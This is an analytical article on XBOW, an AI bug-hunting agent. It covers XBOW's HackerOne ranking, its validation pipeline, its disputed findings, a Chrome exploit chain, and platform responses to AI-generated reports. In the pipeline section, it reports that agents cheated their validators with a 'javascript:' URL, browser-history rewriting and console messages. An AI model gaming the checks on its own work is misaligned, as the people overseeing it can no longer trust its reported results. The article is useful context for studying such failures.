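# AI bug-hunting agents in bug bounties: XBOW, HackerOne and Bugcrowd

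## How did an AI system reach the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard?

A bug bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws in its software that let someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. Many organisations run these programs through a platform, a company that publishes the rules, passes on the reports and ranks the people who send them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are two of the best-known platforms. In June 2025, an AI system led HackerOne's US ranking for the first time. The system, XBOW, is an automated penetration tester, which means it attacks software with the owner's permission to find vulnerabilities. A startup of the same name sells it.

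How much that rank means depends on what HackerOne counts.

### How HackerOne scores a report

Each program has a scope, which lists the websites and apps that outsiders may attack, and rules on which kinds of flaw it will consider. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) accepts reports in much the same way but normally pays nothing for them. In HackerOne's survey for *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 47% of its community took part in VDPs, and 57% of those did so to build their reputation on the platform.

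According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report starts as "new" and then goes through triage, which checks that the bug is valid, serious and not already reported before the report goes to engineers. Some programs pay for HackerOne's staff to check reports before the program does its own check. Each outcome changes the hunter's reputation, a points total that starts at 100.

| Outcome | Meaning | Reputation |
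|---|---|---|
| Triaged | The program accepts the flaw as real and plans a fix | +7 |
| Resolved | The program has fixed the flaw | Keeps the +7 |
| Duplicate | The program already knew about the flaw | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report |
| Informative | The report is accurate but calls for no fix | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible flaw | −5, or 0 if the hunter withdraws it |
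| Spam | The report describes no real vulnerability, or is abusive | −10 |

A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, according to HackerOne's *Reputation* page. The amount depends on how the payment compares with that program's average, and the full 50 goes to bounties at least one standard deviation above it. A resolved report with a top bounty therefore earns 57 points. HackerOne states these values for paid programs and challenges. If an ordinary VDP report earns the same seven points on acceptance, eight of them come to 56, about as much as one exceptional paid finding. (Reports to one product tier, Essential VDP, earn nothing.)

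Reputation is a running total, so it rewards volume. HackerOne conceded this in *Expanding Reputation*, which introduced two averages, Signal and Impact. Signal is the average reputation per report, from −10 to 7, and excludes duplicates, informative reports and reports the hunter withdrew. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, and covers only paid programs. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of two hunters, Alice and Bob, who have 141 points each. Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, so Bob submitted more reports, or worse ones, to reach the same total.

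Some of HackerOne's rankings use these averages. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies reputation by the hunter's percentile on both. The country ranking, which XBOW led in June 2025, counts only reputation gained, so a hunter with a large number of modest findings can lead it. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards* page, it covers only hunters who have chosen to list a country.

### From puzzles to live websites

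Oege de Moor says in SecurityWeek that he founded XBOW in January 2024. A former computer science professor at Oxford, he had earlier founded Semmle, whose software looked for flaws in source code. After GitHub bought Semmle, he started the Copilot coding assistant there. He told Sequoia Capital, one of his investors, in the interview *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* that he had been embarrassed that Semmle's researchers still hand-wrote their exploits, the working attacks that prove a flaw is real. Nico Waisman, one of those researchers, became XBOW's head of security and recruited human hackers to help train the system. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security professor at New York University, joined as an AI researcher.

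The company began with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak application and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. Having the flag proves the player succeeded, so nobody needs to judge the answer. XBOW (2024) used 543 puzzles from the training providers PortSwigger and PentesterLab. The system solved 75% of them, but de Moor was suspicious at first because the puzzles were so well known that their answers were probably in the underlying language model's training data.

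XBOW then had penetration testing firms write 104 new challenges, and hired five professionals to attempt them in 40 hours. In the results XBOW published in August 2024, the most senior of the five, Federico Muttis, solved 85% and the runner-up 59%. The AI system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes, though Muttis beat it on the hardest challenges. The test was small, and XBOW ran it on its own product. Later work makes the score look less remarkable. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, gave the 104 challenges to general coding assistants with nothing security-specific added. The best of them, Codex running GPT-5, solved 70 in a single pass on a budget of 75 cents per challenge, and newer models did substantially better. Dhakal and colleagues also warn that the benchmark leaves out reconnaissance and reading program scopes, which take up much of a bounty hunter's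 time.

XBOW's team next turned to real software on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged applications. The figures come from Dolan-Gavitt (2025), *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference. From about 25 million repositories, the team picked out those that looked like realistic web applications, partly by asking a language model. They planted flags inside each application and attacked it 100 times for each of four kinds of flaw. By August 2025 they had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of roughly 650 more, because finding maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate.

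Open-source applications are usually smaller than commercial production systems, though, and XBOW's agents could read their source code. On HackerOne, the agents would have no source code and no planted flags, and each target's owner would decide whether a finding counted.

### The pipeline

In February 2025, HackerOne admitted its first "hackbots", its word for AI systems that hunt for vulnerabilities and report them, according to *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* by its co-founder Michiel Prins. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, which Waisman's team published on 24 June 2025, gives the fullest description of how XBOW worked on HackerOne.

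Bug bounty programs write their scopes and policies for human readers, so XBOW began by extracting the rules with language models and "some manual curation". This went wrong at least once, when a program that forbade automatic scanners removed XBOW.

The software then had to choose which sites to attack, since HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets and every attack uses computing time. It expanded the permitted domains into lists of subdomains and scored each site's promise as a target, based on whether it had login forms or a firewall, how many endpoints were reachable, which technologies it used and how it redirected visitors.

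Large companies keep many near-copies of a site for testing, and a flaw in one copy is probably in the others too. XBOW grouped the copies by text and appearance so that its agents could concentrate on one site per group. For text, it used SimHash, which reduces a page's content to a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the content changes slightly. Image hashing does the same for a screenshot. Reporting every copy separately would have gained XBOW little, because HackerOne gives no points for duplicates of a hunter's own reports.

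To find bugs, a language model uses a set of attack tools, including a browser in which it can click through pages and fill in forms. Guardrails block destructive actions, such as deleting a database table to prove that it can be done. Each run has a limited number of steps, and because language models are unreliable, de Moor ran the system many times. The system also improved during the months it was climbing the leaderboard. Ziegler (2025) reports in *Agents Built From Alloys* that success rates on XBOW's fixed benchmarks rose from 25% to 55% after a design change that spring, with the number of steps kept limited.

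An agent that makes this many attempts will raise many false alarms, and Dolan-Gavitt used the example of a medical test to explain why an accurate check is not enough to fix this. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so if a language model only gives its opinion on whether findings are genuine, most of the ones it approves will be false.

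XBOW's solution was the validator, an automated check that a suspected vulnerability can be exploited. The agent has to supply evidence in a fixed form, and a separate program tests it.

Cross-site scripting shows how this works. In this attack, someone gets a website to send their own JavaScript to another visitor, whose browser runs it as if it belonged to the site. An agent that reports such a flaw must provide a web address that triggers it, with login data if the page requires any. The validator opens the address in a headless browser, which runs under program control without a window, and checks that a pop-up with an agreed message appears and comes from the target's own host. If it does, the flaw is confirmed, regardless of the model's confidence.

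The team had to repair even this check. At first they forgot to restrict the type of address, and an agent submitted one beginning with "javascript:", which runs a script without any flaw in the target. Later, an agent rewrote the browser's history, which it could do because the team had switched off the browser rule that keeps websites from tampering with each other. A third cheat relied on the check accepting a message in the browser's console instead of a pop-up. Dolan-Gavitt's slides include the line "Cheating is easier than finding 0day!" A "0day" is a flaw that nobody has reported before.

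The validators also determined much of what XBOW could usefully look for. Scripting flaws, links that redirect visitors to a hostile site and the poisoning of a site's stored pages can all be checked fully automatically, without help from the target. XBOW used a looser check for database injection. The agent supplies two requests that should make the database pause for one second and five seconds respectively, and XBOW's code measures the difference. Dolan-Gavitt put this in a group of checks with somewhat more false positives. Business-logic flaws, where every part of an application works as written but the combination lets a user do something the owner never wanted, are much harder to confirm by machine. When XBOW found one in the project management tool Redmine, a person had first planted secrets in the application by hand. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s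 success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the flaws such tools find vary widely in impact but are generally easy to test for and to confirm with a program.

### What people did

XBOW wrote in June 2025 that its system "requires no human input". That is accurate mainly for the work between receiving a target and producing a finding. De Moor told CyberScoop that someone has to give the system a web address and perhaps credentials, after which it works alone. On HackerOne, people also corrected the system's interpretation of program rules and designed the scoring used to prioritize sites. Engineers treated a task that took more than 100 attempts as a sign that the model needed adjusting. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

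That last step makes it hard to judge the software on its own. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by late June, but its account doesn't include how many findings reviewers rejected before submission. In a Hacker News discussion started that month by the user summarity, one commenter asked how much of each morning was spent on review and what share of the candidates proved real. Dolan-Gavitt replied to another comment that every report came with executable proof. That addresses the suspicion that XBOW was submitting hallucinated bugs, but it doesn't answer the commenter's questions. The rank would be mostly the software's achievement if reviewers rejected one finding in twenty, but that of a team with a very productive tool if they rejected half. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the kind of flaw, which suggests that the software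 deserves most of the credit, although the estimate is the company's own.

### Which ranking, and when

XBOW announced its first place on 24 June 2025, the same day as a $75 million funding round. *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* (de Moor, 2025), the announcement, says only that this happened "earlier this year" and describes XBOW as "outperforming every human participant". Prins, for HackerOne, confirmed only that XBOW had reached the top of the US leaderboard, measured by reputation. That leaderboard leaves out hunters in other countries and anyone who has not listed a country, so it cannot show that XBOW beat every human on the platform.

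XBOW's claim to first place worldwide came later and refers to a single quarter. On 18 August, Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had "reached #1 globally in Q2" just before that month's Black Hat conference. HackerOne lets users filter its leaderboard by quarter, by year or over all time, so the claim covers April to June 2025, not career totals. Waisman does not explain how XBOW took the lead for a quarter that had ended weeks before. XBOW had well over a hundred reports awaiting a decision in June, and late decisions on reports from the spring could have moved it into first place.

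In the same post, Waisman wrote that XBOW would stop competing for the top of the leaderboard. He said the company had answered its founding question, whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release. It would still use HackerOne to try out experimental capabilities. Cost may also have been a reason, since de Moor had told CyberScoop that the system earned less in bounties than it cost to run. That August, HackerOne also began to rank individuals and collectives separately, as its *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes.

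In late 2026 XBOW still advertised on its homepage that it had "ranked #1 on HackerOne above every human researcher", without mentioning a country or quarter.

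## How good and how serious were XBOW's findings?

HackerOne's country ranking rewards volume, so XBOW's rank is weak evidence of quality. Program owners' decisions on its reports are better evidence, and XBOW published those decisions in June 2025.

### What became of the reports

| Outcome by late June 2025 | Reports | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
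| New | 33 | 3% |
| Pending program review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | about 16 | 2% |

The last row is there because XBOW gave its total only as "nearly 1,060", while the outcomes it listed add up to 1,044.

Programs had accepted 433 of the 1,060 reports by that date, or about 41%, counting both resolved and triaged ones. Yet XBOW wrote in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue. Its own figures contradict this, since 158 reports had no decision yet and 245 had ended as informative or not applicable. The post also refers to "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", which is hard to reconcile with 1,060 submissions, even with the 174 Docker Hub flaws included.

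The 41% slightly understates XBOW's success rate, though, because it counts undecided reports as failures. Programs had accepted 49% of the 886 reports they had decided on. Another 208 of those were duplicates, which usually described real flaws that the programs already knew about. Including duplicates raises the share to 72%.

The informative reports are harder to judge. According to XBOW, many came from programs that exclude flaws in third-party software or whole classes of attack, such as cache poisoning. In those cases the software had found a real flaw, but XBOW had misread or ignored the program's rules. The program's staff still had to spend time on the reports.

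De Moor gave CyberScoop a false-positive rate of 0 to 10%. The rate on HackerOne was within that range, at 4% of decided reports, if only the "not applicable" reports count as false. It was 28% if the informative ones count too. XBOW's staff reviewed the findings before submission, so neither number measures the software alone.

The gap between the two numbers comes partly from how XBOW checks its findings. An attack can pass a validator and still be something the owner meant to allow. Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of home storage devices whose web interface deliberately lets users read any file on the machine. He also described a trade-off in how much proof to require. Accepting a single request that returns one well-known system file lets through more false positives, while requiring a script that can fetch any file by name misses more real flaws. XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the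 Loop with Diego Jurado*, a summary of a podcast interview with one of its researchers, puts reducing false positives ahead of finding as many bugs as possible.

The share of XBOW's reports judged valid also varied widely between programs. In the Hacker News discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, the user jamessinghal copied figures from XBOW's public profile showing that 22 of its 24 closed reports to Walt Disney were valid, compared with 3 of 43 to AT&T. Another commenter pointed out that Disney pays no bounties while AT&T pays up to $5,000, and suggested that other people had already found the easy bugs at AT&T. A third replied that Disney's program covers far more websites and that AT&T's rules exclude far more kinds of report. Both explanations could be true, and two programs are too few to show how much each one matters.

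### What the severity counts can show

XBOW also said that over the previous 90 days, program owners had rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were rated high or critical, which would be impressive if these were ratings of accepted reports.

XBOW's totals include 885 severity ratings but only 433 accepted reports, so at least 452 ratings, more than half, belong to reports that programs had turned down, already knew about or not yet decided on. XBOW did not break severity down by outcome, so anywhere from none to all of the 296 high and critical ratings could belong to accepted reports.

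The number of ratings is almost the same as the number of decided reports, 886. XBOW may have counted the ratings on all decided reports, whatever the decision. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the ratings cover 90 days and the outcomes cover XBOW's whole time on the platform.

### The 2025 dispute

Michiel Prins of HackerOne told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. He gave the example of business-logic flaws, which an AI can find only if it understands what the application is for and how the business uses it. Some human hunters earn their living from many small bugs and others from a few critical ones. Prins placed XBOW in the first group, citing a score of around 17.

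This number fits HackerOne's Impact score, the average reputation per bounty. CyberScoop calls it a reputation score, which must be a mix-up, because the 433 accepted reports alone would be worth about 3,000 reputation points. The number is also too high to be a Signal score.

That reading lets us check the score against HackerOne's points table. A bounty in the top tier earns 50 points, any other bounty above the program's mean earns 25, one below the mean earns 15, and one more than a standard deviation below it earns 10. A hunter who won four slightly below-average bounties for every one slightly above average would have an Impact of 17. If bounties followed a bell curve, the average across all of them would be about 23. Real payouts are less regular, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Prins. XBOW's paid findings seem to have been worth somewhat less than the typical paid finding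 in the same programs. The score excludes everything XBOW sent to programs that don't pay.

In HackerOne's interview about the new leaderboard, Prins also said that individual researchers still find most of the high-impact vulnerabilities. He gave no figures, and HackerOne's business depends on customers continuing to value those researchers.

Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart, Electronic Arts and the US federal government, made a similar criticism after looking at XBOW's badges on HackerOne. The badges were for data leaks, cross-site scripting, command injection and other flaws that automated tools commonly find. She told CyberScoop she wouldn't call the findings rudimentary, but they were "surface material" compared with an in-depth campaign.

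Koran's point is about depth, and a shallow flaw can still do great harm. Prins's list of what hackbots do well includes remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's server. That flaw is often easy to confirm and is among the most serious. The severity of XBOW's findings therefore depends less on which types of bug it could find than on the mix it actually found.

The evidence on what kinds of flaws XBOW found is patchy. XBOW claimed "a full spectrum" of vulnerabilities, from remote code execution to exposed passwords and keys. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a former security researcher, attributes 90% of XBOW's score to cross-site scripting. The writer, who was building a company in the same field, took the figure from a colleague's post on X, and the colleague had taken it from the leaderboard's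 category filter. XBOW's own data from a different test partly supports the post's claim, since cross-site scripting made up 52% of the flaws it reported from Docker Hub. The share could well have been higher on HackerOne, because cross-site scripting was one of the few kinds of flaw that XBOW's validators could fully check there.

De Moor rejected the description of XBOW's work as low-level and told CyberScoop that the company would release more complex examples in the following weeks. XBOW had already named one candidate, a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that lets employees connect to their company's network remotely. XBOW wrote that the flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. This is a good answer to the claim that the findings were trivial, since a flaw in a widely used security product matters to many organisations at once. It answers Koran less well,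 because the number of affected hosts does not measure how hard the flaw was to find.

### Unpaid programs and unequal competitors

Several critics said that XBOW had done well mainly in vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), where the lack of payment keeps the best hunters away. The strongest evidence that its success was mainly in VDPs comes from XBOW itself, which wrote that its 303 triaged reports were mostly from VDPs "that acknowledged the issue but did not proceed to resolution". "Mostly" means at least 152 reports, so VDPs account for at least 35% of the 433 reports that programs had accepted. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 130 resolved reports may also have come from VDPs, but XBOW didn't publish a breakdown.

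XBOW's earnings support the same conclusion. The LessWrong post, citing XBOW's profile, puts XBOW's total bounties at less than $40,000 from February 2024, when it opened the account, to early 2026. That averages at most about $92 for each of the 433 reports that programs had accepted by June 2025. Programs may have paid very little per report, but it is more likely that many paid nothing.

The second half of the charge, that XBOW faced little competition, is still an inference. Unpaid programs plausibly attract fewer experienced hunters, but nobody has published how many people were searching the sites where XBOW succeeded. Other people had certainly searched some of those sites, since a fifth of XBOW's reports were duplicates.

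XBOW also put a favorable gloss on its unfixed reports, citing the roughly 45% of its findings still awaiting resolution as a sign of their "volume and impact". But two thirds of those were the triaged reports, mostly held by VDPs that had taken no further action. An owner who accepts a report but leaves the flaw in place may be short of staff or may not think it urgent, and neither explanation supports the claim of impact.

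Critics also objected that the leaderboard was unfair because it ranked XBOW, which had investors, a team and a computing budget, against individuals. Prins agreed. He told CyberScoop that using AI was not unusual among hackers, but that XBOW differed because it is "a company, it's not just one person". HackerOne therefore introduced separate rankings for individuals and collectives. The change settles the fairness objection but has no bearing on whether the bugs were good.

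XBOW hunted for bugs at a loss, which an individual could not have done for long. This affects how much its achievement was worth, because XBOW could pursue small and unpaid bugs that a person working for a living would have skipped. The loss does not show that the approach fails commercially, since the money also bought XBOW training data, tests on live systems and publicity.

Finding such bugs may still be worthwhile. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd told CyberScoop that the internet is full of predictable errors and that systems that run around the clock are well suited to clearing them. Hacker News commenter hinterlands wrote that top researchers don't want this work and that consulting firms cover it unevenly. On that view, XBOW's 2025 record was useful because the work was unglamorous. The record still wasn't evidence that the system could match a leading human researcher on a hard target.

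### The Chrome chain of August 2026

Better evidence on severity came a year later, in October 2026, when XBOW announced that Google had paid it $250,000 for an attack on the Chrome browser that combined three flaws. Security researchers call this an exploit chain, because each flaw gives the attacker the access needed to use the next. XBOW's summary of the Jurado interview describes complex chains as one of the biggest challenges for both human and AI hackers.

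*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August. The chain escaped both of the sandboxes that Chrome uses to confine a web page's code. The inner sandbox limits which memory the JavaScript engine, V8, can reach. The outer one uses the operating system to isolate the process that displays the page from the rest of the computer.

| Stage | Location of the flaw | What the attacker gained |
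|---|---|---|
| 1 | V8, the JavaScript engine | Reading and writing throughout the memory inside V8's sandbox |
| 2 | The decoder for animated WebP images | One chosen change to memory outside that sandbox |
| 3 | Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler | Running code in a process outside Chrome's outer sandbox |

As a result, an attacker could run a program on a Windows user's computer if the user just opened a web page. The first two stages alone would have left the attacker inside the outer sandbox. In XBOW's press release, which the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 published as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), de Moor said that flaws that look less serious separately can add up to a dangerous attack. According to the release, about a billion people use Chrome on Windows, and the flaws could have affected all of them before Google fixed them. XBOW says nobody used the flaws in a real attack.

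The Chrome flaws have much stronger outside confirmation than the 2025 severity counts. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported in *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* that Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws, and that its release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of them. Both are rated high severity. The $250,000 is the most Google offers for a single Chrome report, and XBOW was the first to receive it for a full chain under the rules Google introduced in April 2026. On the day XBOW published its account, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google was quadrupling its base rewards for memory-safety flaws, which include the Crashpad bug.

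Dolan-Gavitt calculated from usage logs that the chain cost roughly $40,000 in charges for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. That is about as much as XBOW earned in bounties on HackerOne over two years, and less than a sixth of the reward. He estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for the same work.

The six days exclude XBOW's earlier work on Chrome. The Hacker News reports that XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January and that its first full Chrome chain took two months. The August team therefore started with experience of the same target, and the $40,000 excludes that earlier work and all salaries.

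The attempt also nearly earned nothing. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* that a first version did not qualify for the reward because Google already knew about one of its flaws. The Hacker News describes this as a near failure of one version of the winning chain. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, only the first usable report of a flaw that Google did not know about can earn a reward, and a flaw counts as known if Google's own automated testing finds it within 48 hours of the report. XBOW was able to replace the known flaw without starting again because it had built the chain from interchangeable parts and prepared backups.

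This answers the criticism that XBOW's agents could contribute only to minor findings, but only for 2026. A browser attack that needs no click is well beyond "surface material". However, GPT-5.6 Sol did not exist when XBOW was climbing the leaderboard, and the agents had access to Chrome's source code, whereas on HackerOne they had worked without source code. The Chrome chain is therefore no reason to think that the 2025 reports were more serious than Prins and Koran believed.

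It does not show that the system can work alone, either. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the stages of the attack. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to combine. They also divided the project into separate campaigns instead of asking one agent for a finished exploit. People influenced the outcome more here than in the HackerOne work, where, by XBOW's account, the software went from a web address to a finding without help.

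The press release describes the team as one researcher working with AI agents, and The Hacker News identifies that researcher as Dolan-Gavitt. He is a security specialist, so the result shows what the agents can do for an expert. How far a less experienced person would get with the same $40,000 is unknown. According to Antipov's headline, XBOW's AI assembled the chain independently, but he warns at the end of the article that the result does not prove the AI worked without people.

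## What do HackerOne and Bugcrowd say about AI-assisted hunting?

XBOW's staff reviewed its findings before they went to bug bounty programs. Many other people now hunt with AI, and some submit the model's output without checking it. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have therefore had to decide which AI-assisted reports to accept and who is responsible for the bad ones.

### HackerOne's rules for hackbots

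HackerOne began allowing hackbots in February 2025 under special rules, and CyberScoop reports that a person must validate their findings. Individual programs can still forbid automated testing, as did the program that removed XBOW. In summer 2025, Prins advised programs to rewrite such rules and judge a report by its quality, no matter how the sender found the flaw. He also expected hackbots to keep improving at finding low- and medium-severity bugs, so he told programs to update their bounty tables and keep rewarding what mattered most to their business.

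Prins acknowledged that language models also report flaws that don't exist, and that these reports are hard to tell from genuine ones. He said HackerOne itself had to offer better validation to deal with them. In July 2025, HackerOne launched Hai Triage, a paid service in which AI agents and people check reports together (HackerOne, 2025).

Prins compared the leaderboard split that August to the existing separation between bounty programs and vulnerability disclosure programs. The split separates accounts that belong to one person from accounts that belong to a group, though the announcement contrasted individuals with "AI-powered collectives". An individual who uses AI still competes with other individuals.

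Prins told HackerOne's interviewer that hackbots do well on "deterministic" flaws, where a given input produces a predictable result. His examples were cross-site scripting, remote code execution and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf, often to systems that outsiders cannot reach. He said hackbots were still weak at finding business-logic flaws. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd made a similar distinction in 2025, telling CyberScoop that language models work well with firm instructions and clear feedback. He expected them to compete with people mainly in the initial discovery of bugs, which he said "isn't the hard part".

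Fully autonomous systems submitted less than 1% of HackerOne's valid reports in the year to June 2025. HEAL Security's summary of HackerOne's 2025 report puts their total at 560, mostly of surface-level flaws. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts about 84,900 valid reports from everyone. XBOW's 433 accepted reports were probably most of the 560. In the same year, 67% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed said they used AI or automation tools, and people using such tools, rather than autonomous systems, changed the platforms in 2026.

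### How large was the surge?

The best measure of how quickly hunters adopted AI comes from Wordfence, a security company that runs a bounty program for WordPress software, outside both platforms. Wordfence began asking researchers about AI use in late November 2025. According to its report *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), 16% of reports in the first full week involved AI, and about 66% did by the following spring. These figures rely on researchers disclosing their own AI use, so the true figures could be higher.

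In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's head of operations, Lee, dates the surge in reports to February 2026, when more advanced models came out and report volume across the industry rose by over 100%. The surge affected public programs more than private ones. It affected programs that cover open-source code the most, because many people ran AI scanners over the same code and reported the same flaws.

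In an April press release for a new validation product, HackerOne said that submissions had grown 76% year over year to a record in March. It said that about 25% were confirmed exploitable, a share that had "held steady", and that critical and high-severity flaws made up 32% of vulnerabilities, up from a range of 26–28%. If the 25% figure is right, the additional reports were as likely to describe real flaws as the earlier ones.

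HackerOne's annual totals make that hard to believe. HackerOne (2026) counts 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, only 9% more than the year before. If submissions stayed at the previous year's level until January and then ran 76% higher from February to June, the year's total would rise by about 32%, and so would valid reports if the valid share held steady. An increase of only 9% implies that the share fell from 25% to about 21%. The figures could still be consistent, since many spring reports may have been waiting for a decision in June, and "confirmed exploitable" may not mean the same as "valid". Even so, valid reports grew much less than submissions within the year.

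In March 2026, Bugcrowd wrote that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, even without counting legitimate reports from traditional hunting. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes this as a quadrupling of submissions, but a queue can quadruple when submissions rise by much less. Suppose triagers clear 1,000 reports a week and 500 are waiting. If submissions rise from 1,000 a week to 1,557, an increase of only 56%, the queue grows by 334% in three weeks, to 2,171. Bugcrowd's 334% and HackerOne's 76% therefore don't show that Bugcrowd had the bigger surge.

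### What Bugcrowd did about "sloptimism"

Bugcrowd calls submitting hopeful, unchecked AI reports "sloptimism". It traced the reports to three main sources, including novices who let AI agents hunt for bugs and didn't check the results. Another source, automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk, accounted for a smaller but growing share.

The third source was firms that seemed to be training AI systems on Bugcrowd's triage. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's attempts, and having experts judge suspected vulnerabilities is expensive. A firm could collect those judgments for free by sending thin reports from many fake accounts. Bugcrowd says it linked some of the offending accounts to security organisations, but it has not named the organisations or said how many reports they sent.

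Its penalties depend on the offence:

| Conduct | Bugcrowd's response |
|---|---|
| Submission farming | Permanent ban, with an appeal that requires proof of identity |
| 10 or more invalid reports | Identity check before the account can submit again |
| 10 or more invalid reports in a row | Review, and possibly a 30-day suspension if unchecked AI output was the cause |
| Claiming common bugs at a program's launch without showing impact | Enforcement under the conduct rules |

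In May, Bugcrowd extended identity checks to everyone who submits to the bounty programs it manages. It also limited how many open reports an account with a poor record can have at once. Every submission now has to go through a browser with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated programs. An AI system can still find a flaw and write the report, but a person has to send it.

Vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) still don't require an identity check, so that newcomers have somewhere to start. A firm that wants verdicts on its reports for training doesn't need the bounty, so it could send them to VDPs. The bans and the CAPTCHA still apply there, but without the identity check, a banned firm could more easily return under a new name.

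HackerOne started from a similar principle. Lee writes that its revised code of conduct makes researchers responsible for what they submit, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft. Its tone was milder. Bugcrowd described fake accounts and farming, but Lee described researchers who hadn't realized how much work they were causing and who adjusted once told. HackerOne's most concrete response was to change the order in which people read reports. Its chief executive, Sprague (2026), explains in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and new findings now go first, and others wait longer. She admits that this is fair only if a capable newcomer can move up quickly.

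Lee adds, without describing them, that HackerOne has built detection and enforcement mechanisms, whereas Bugcrowd has published its thresholds and penalties. Bugcrowd's checks are also meant to confirm that one individual is behind an account, while HackerOne has a ranking for groups.

### Cheap reports and expensive checks

In a post for Bugcrowd, David Brumley argues that AI has disrupted every system that depends on people to check things. To write a convincing vulnerability report, a person once had to understand the code, reproduce the problem and build a demonstration, which kept most empty reports out. A language model can now produce the same structure and tone with almost no effort, while checking whether the flaw exists takes as much work as before. Courts have the same problem with invented precedents, and scientific conferences with invented citations.

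Brumley compares this to email spam, which providers brought under control over about a decade by combining identity checks, sender reputation, rate limits and filters. Bugcrowd's new rules closely follow that approach. Brumley expects bug reports to be harder to control, since a person can usually recognize spam at a glance but may need hours to show that a reported flaw doesn't exist.

The argument is strongest for reports that only describe a flaw. If a report includes an exploit that a program can run, checking it can also take little effort, as it did with XBOW's validators. Brumley accepts this, and the remedy he stresses most is that no person should spend time on a report that has neither a reproducible demonstration nor automatic validation. Someone would still have to decide whether the behavior is intended and how much harm it could do.

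Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* gives an idea of how much of the work of checking reports AI can take over. Elastic, a software company with a program on HackerOne, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical one. Elastic's own AI system analyses a report for roughly $2, and its verdict matched the human decision on 85% of 764 past reports. That figure overstates how well the system works, because most reports deserve rejection and a system that rejected everything would also match the human decision much of the time. After early tuning on a sample of 300 reports, about a third of those the system would have accepted had been rejected by people. Elastic still leaves every final decision to a person. AI has therefore made reports easier to check, but not by as much as it has made them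 easier to write.

Brumley opposes a ban on AI-assisted reports. He argues that nobody can reliably tell whether a model wrote a text, and that some of the best research now uses AI. Wordfence's figures support him, since a ban there would have excluded about two thirds of reports by April 2026, or encouraged researchers to hide their use of AI.

### What the programs did

Some programs had already stopped paying for reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their paid bounty in January 2026 after what its founder, Daniel Stenberg, called an "explosion in AI slop reports". Brumley mentions a run of 20 submissions early that year, none of which identified a real vulnerability. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports and hopes to resume it once it has better filters.

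By May, curl's problem was the volume of good reports. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, quotes Stenberg as saying that the slop was "gone" and that curl was getting more and more good reports, nearly all of them made with AI. The slop may have stopped partly because curl no longer paid for reports, which removed the motive for sending junk. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, also saw less slop and more valid concerns, so better models probably mattered too. Good reports can still overwhelm a team. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were using AI to find the same bugs.

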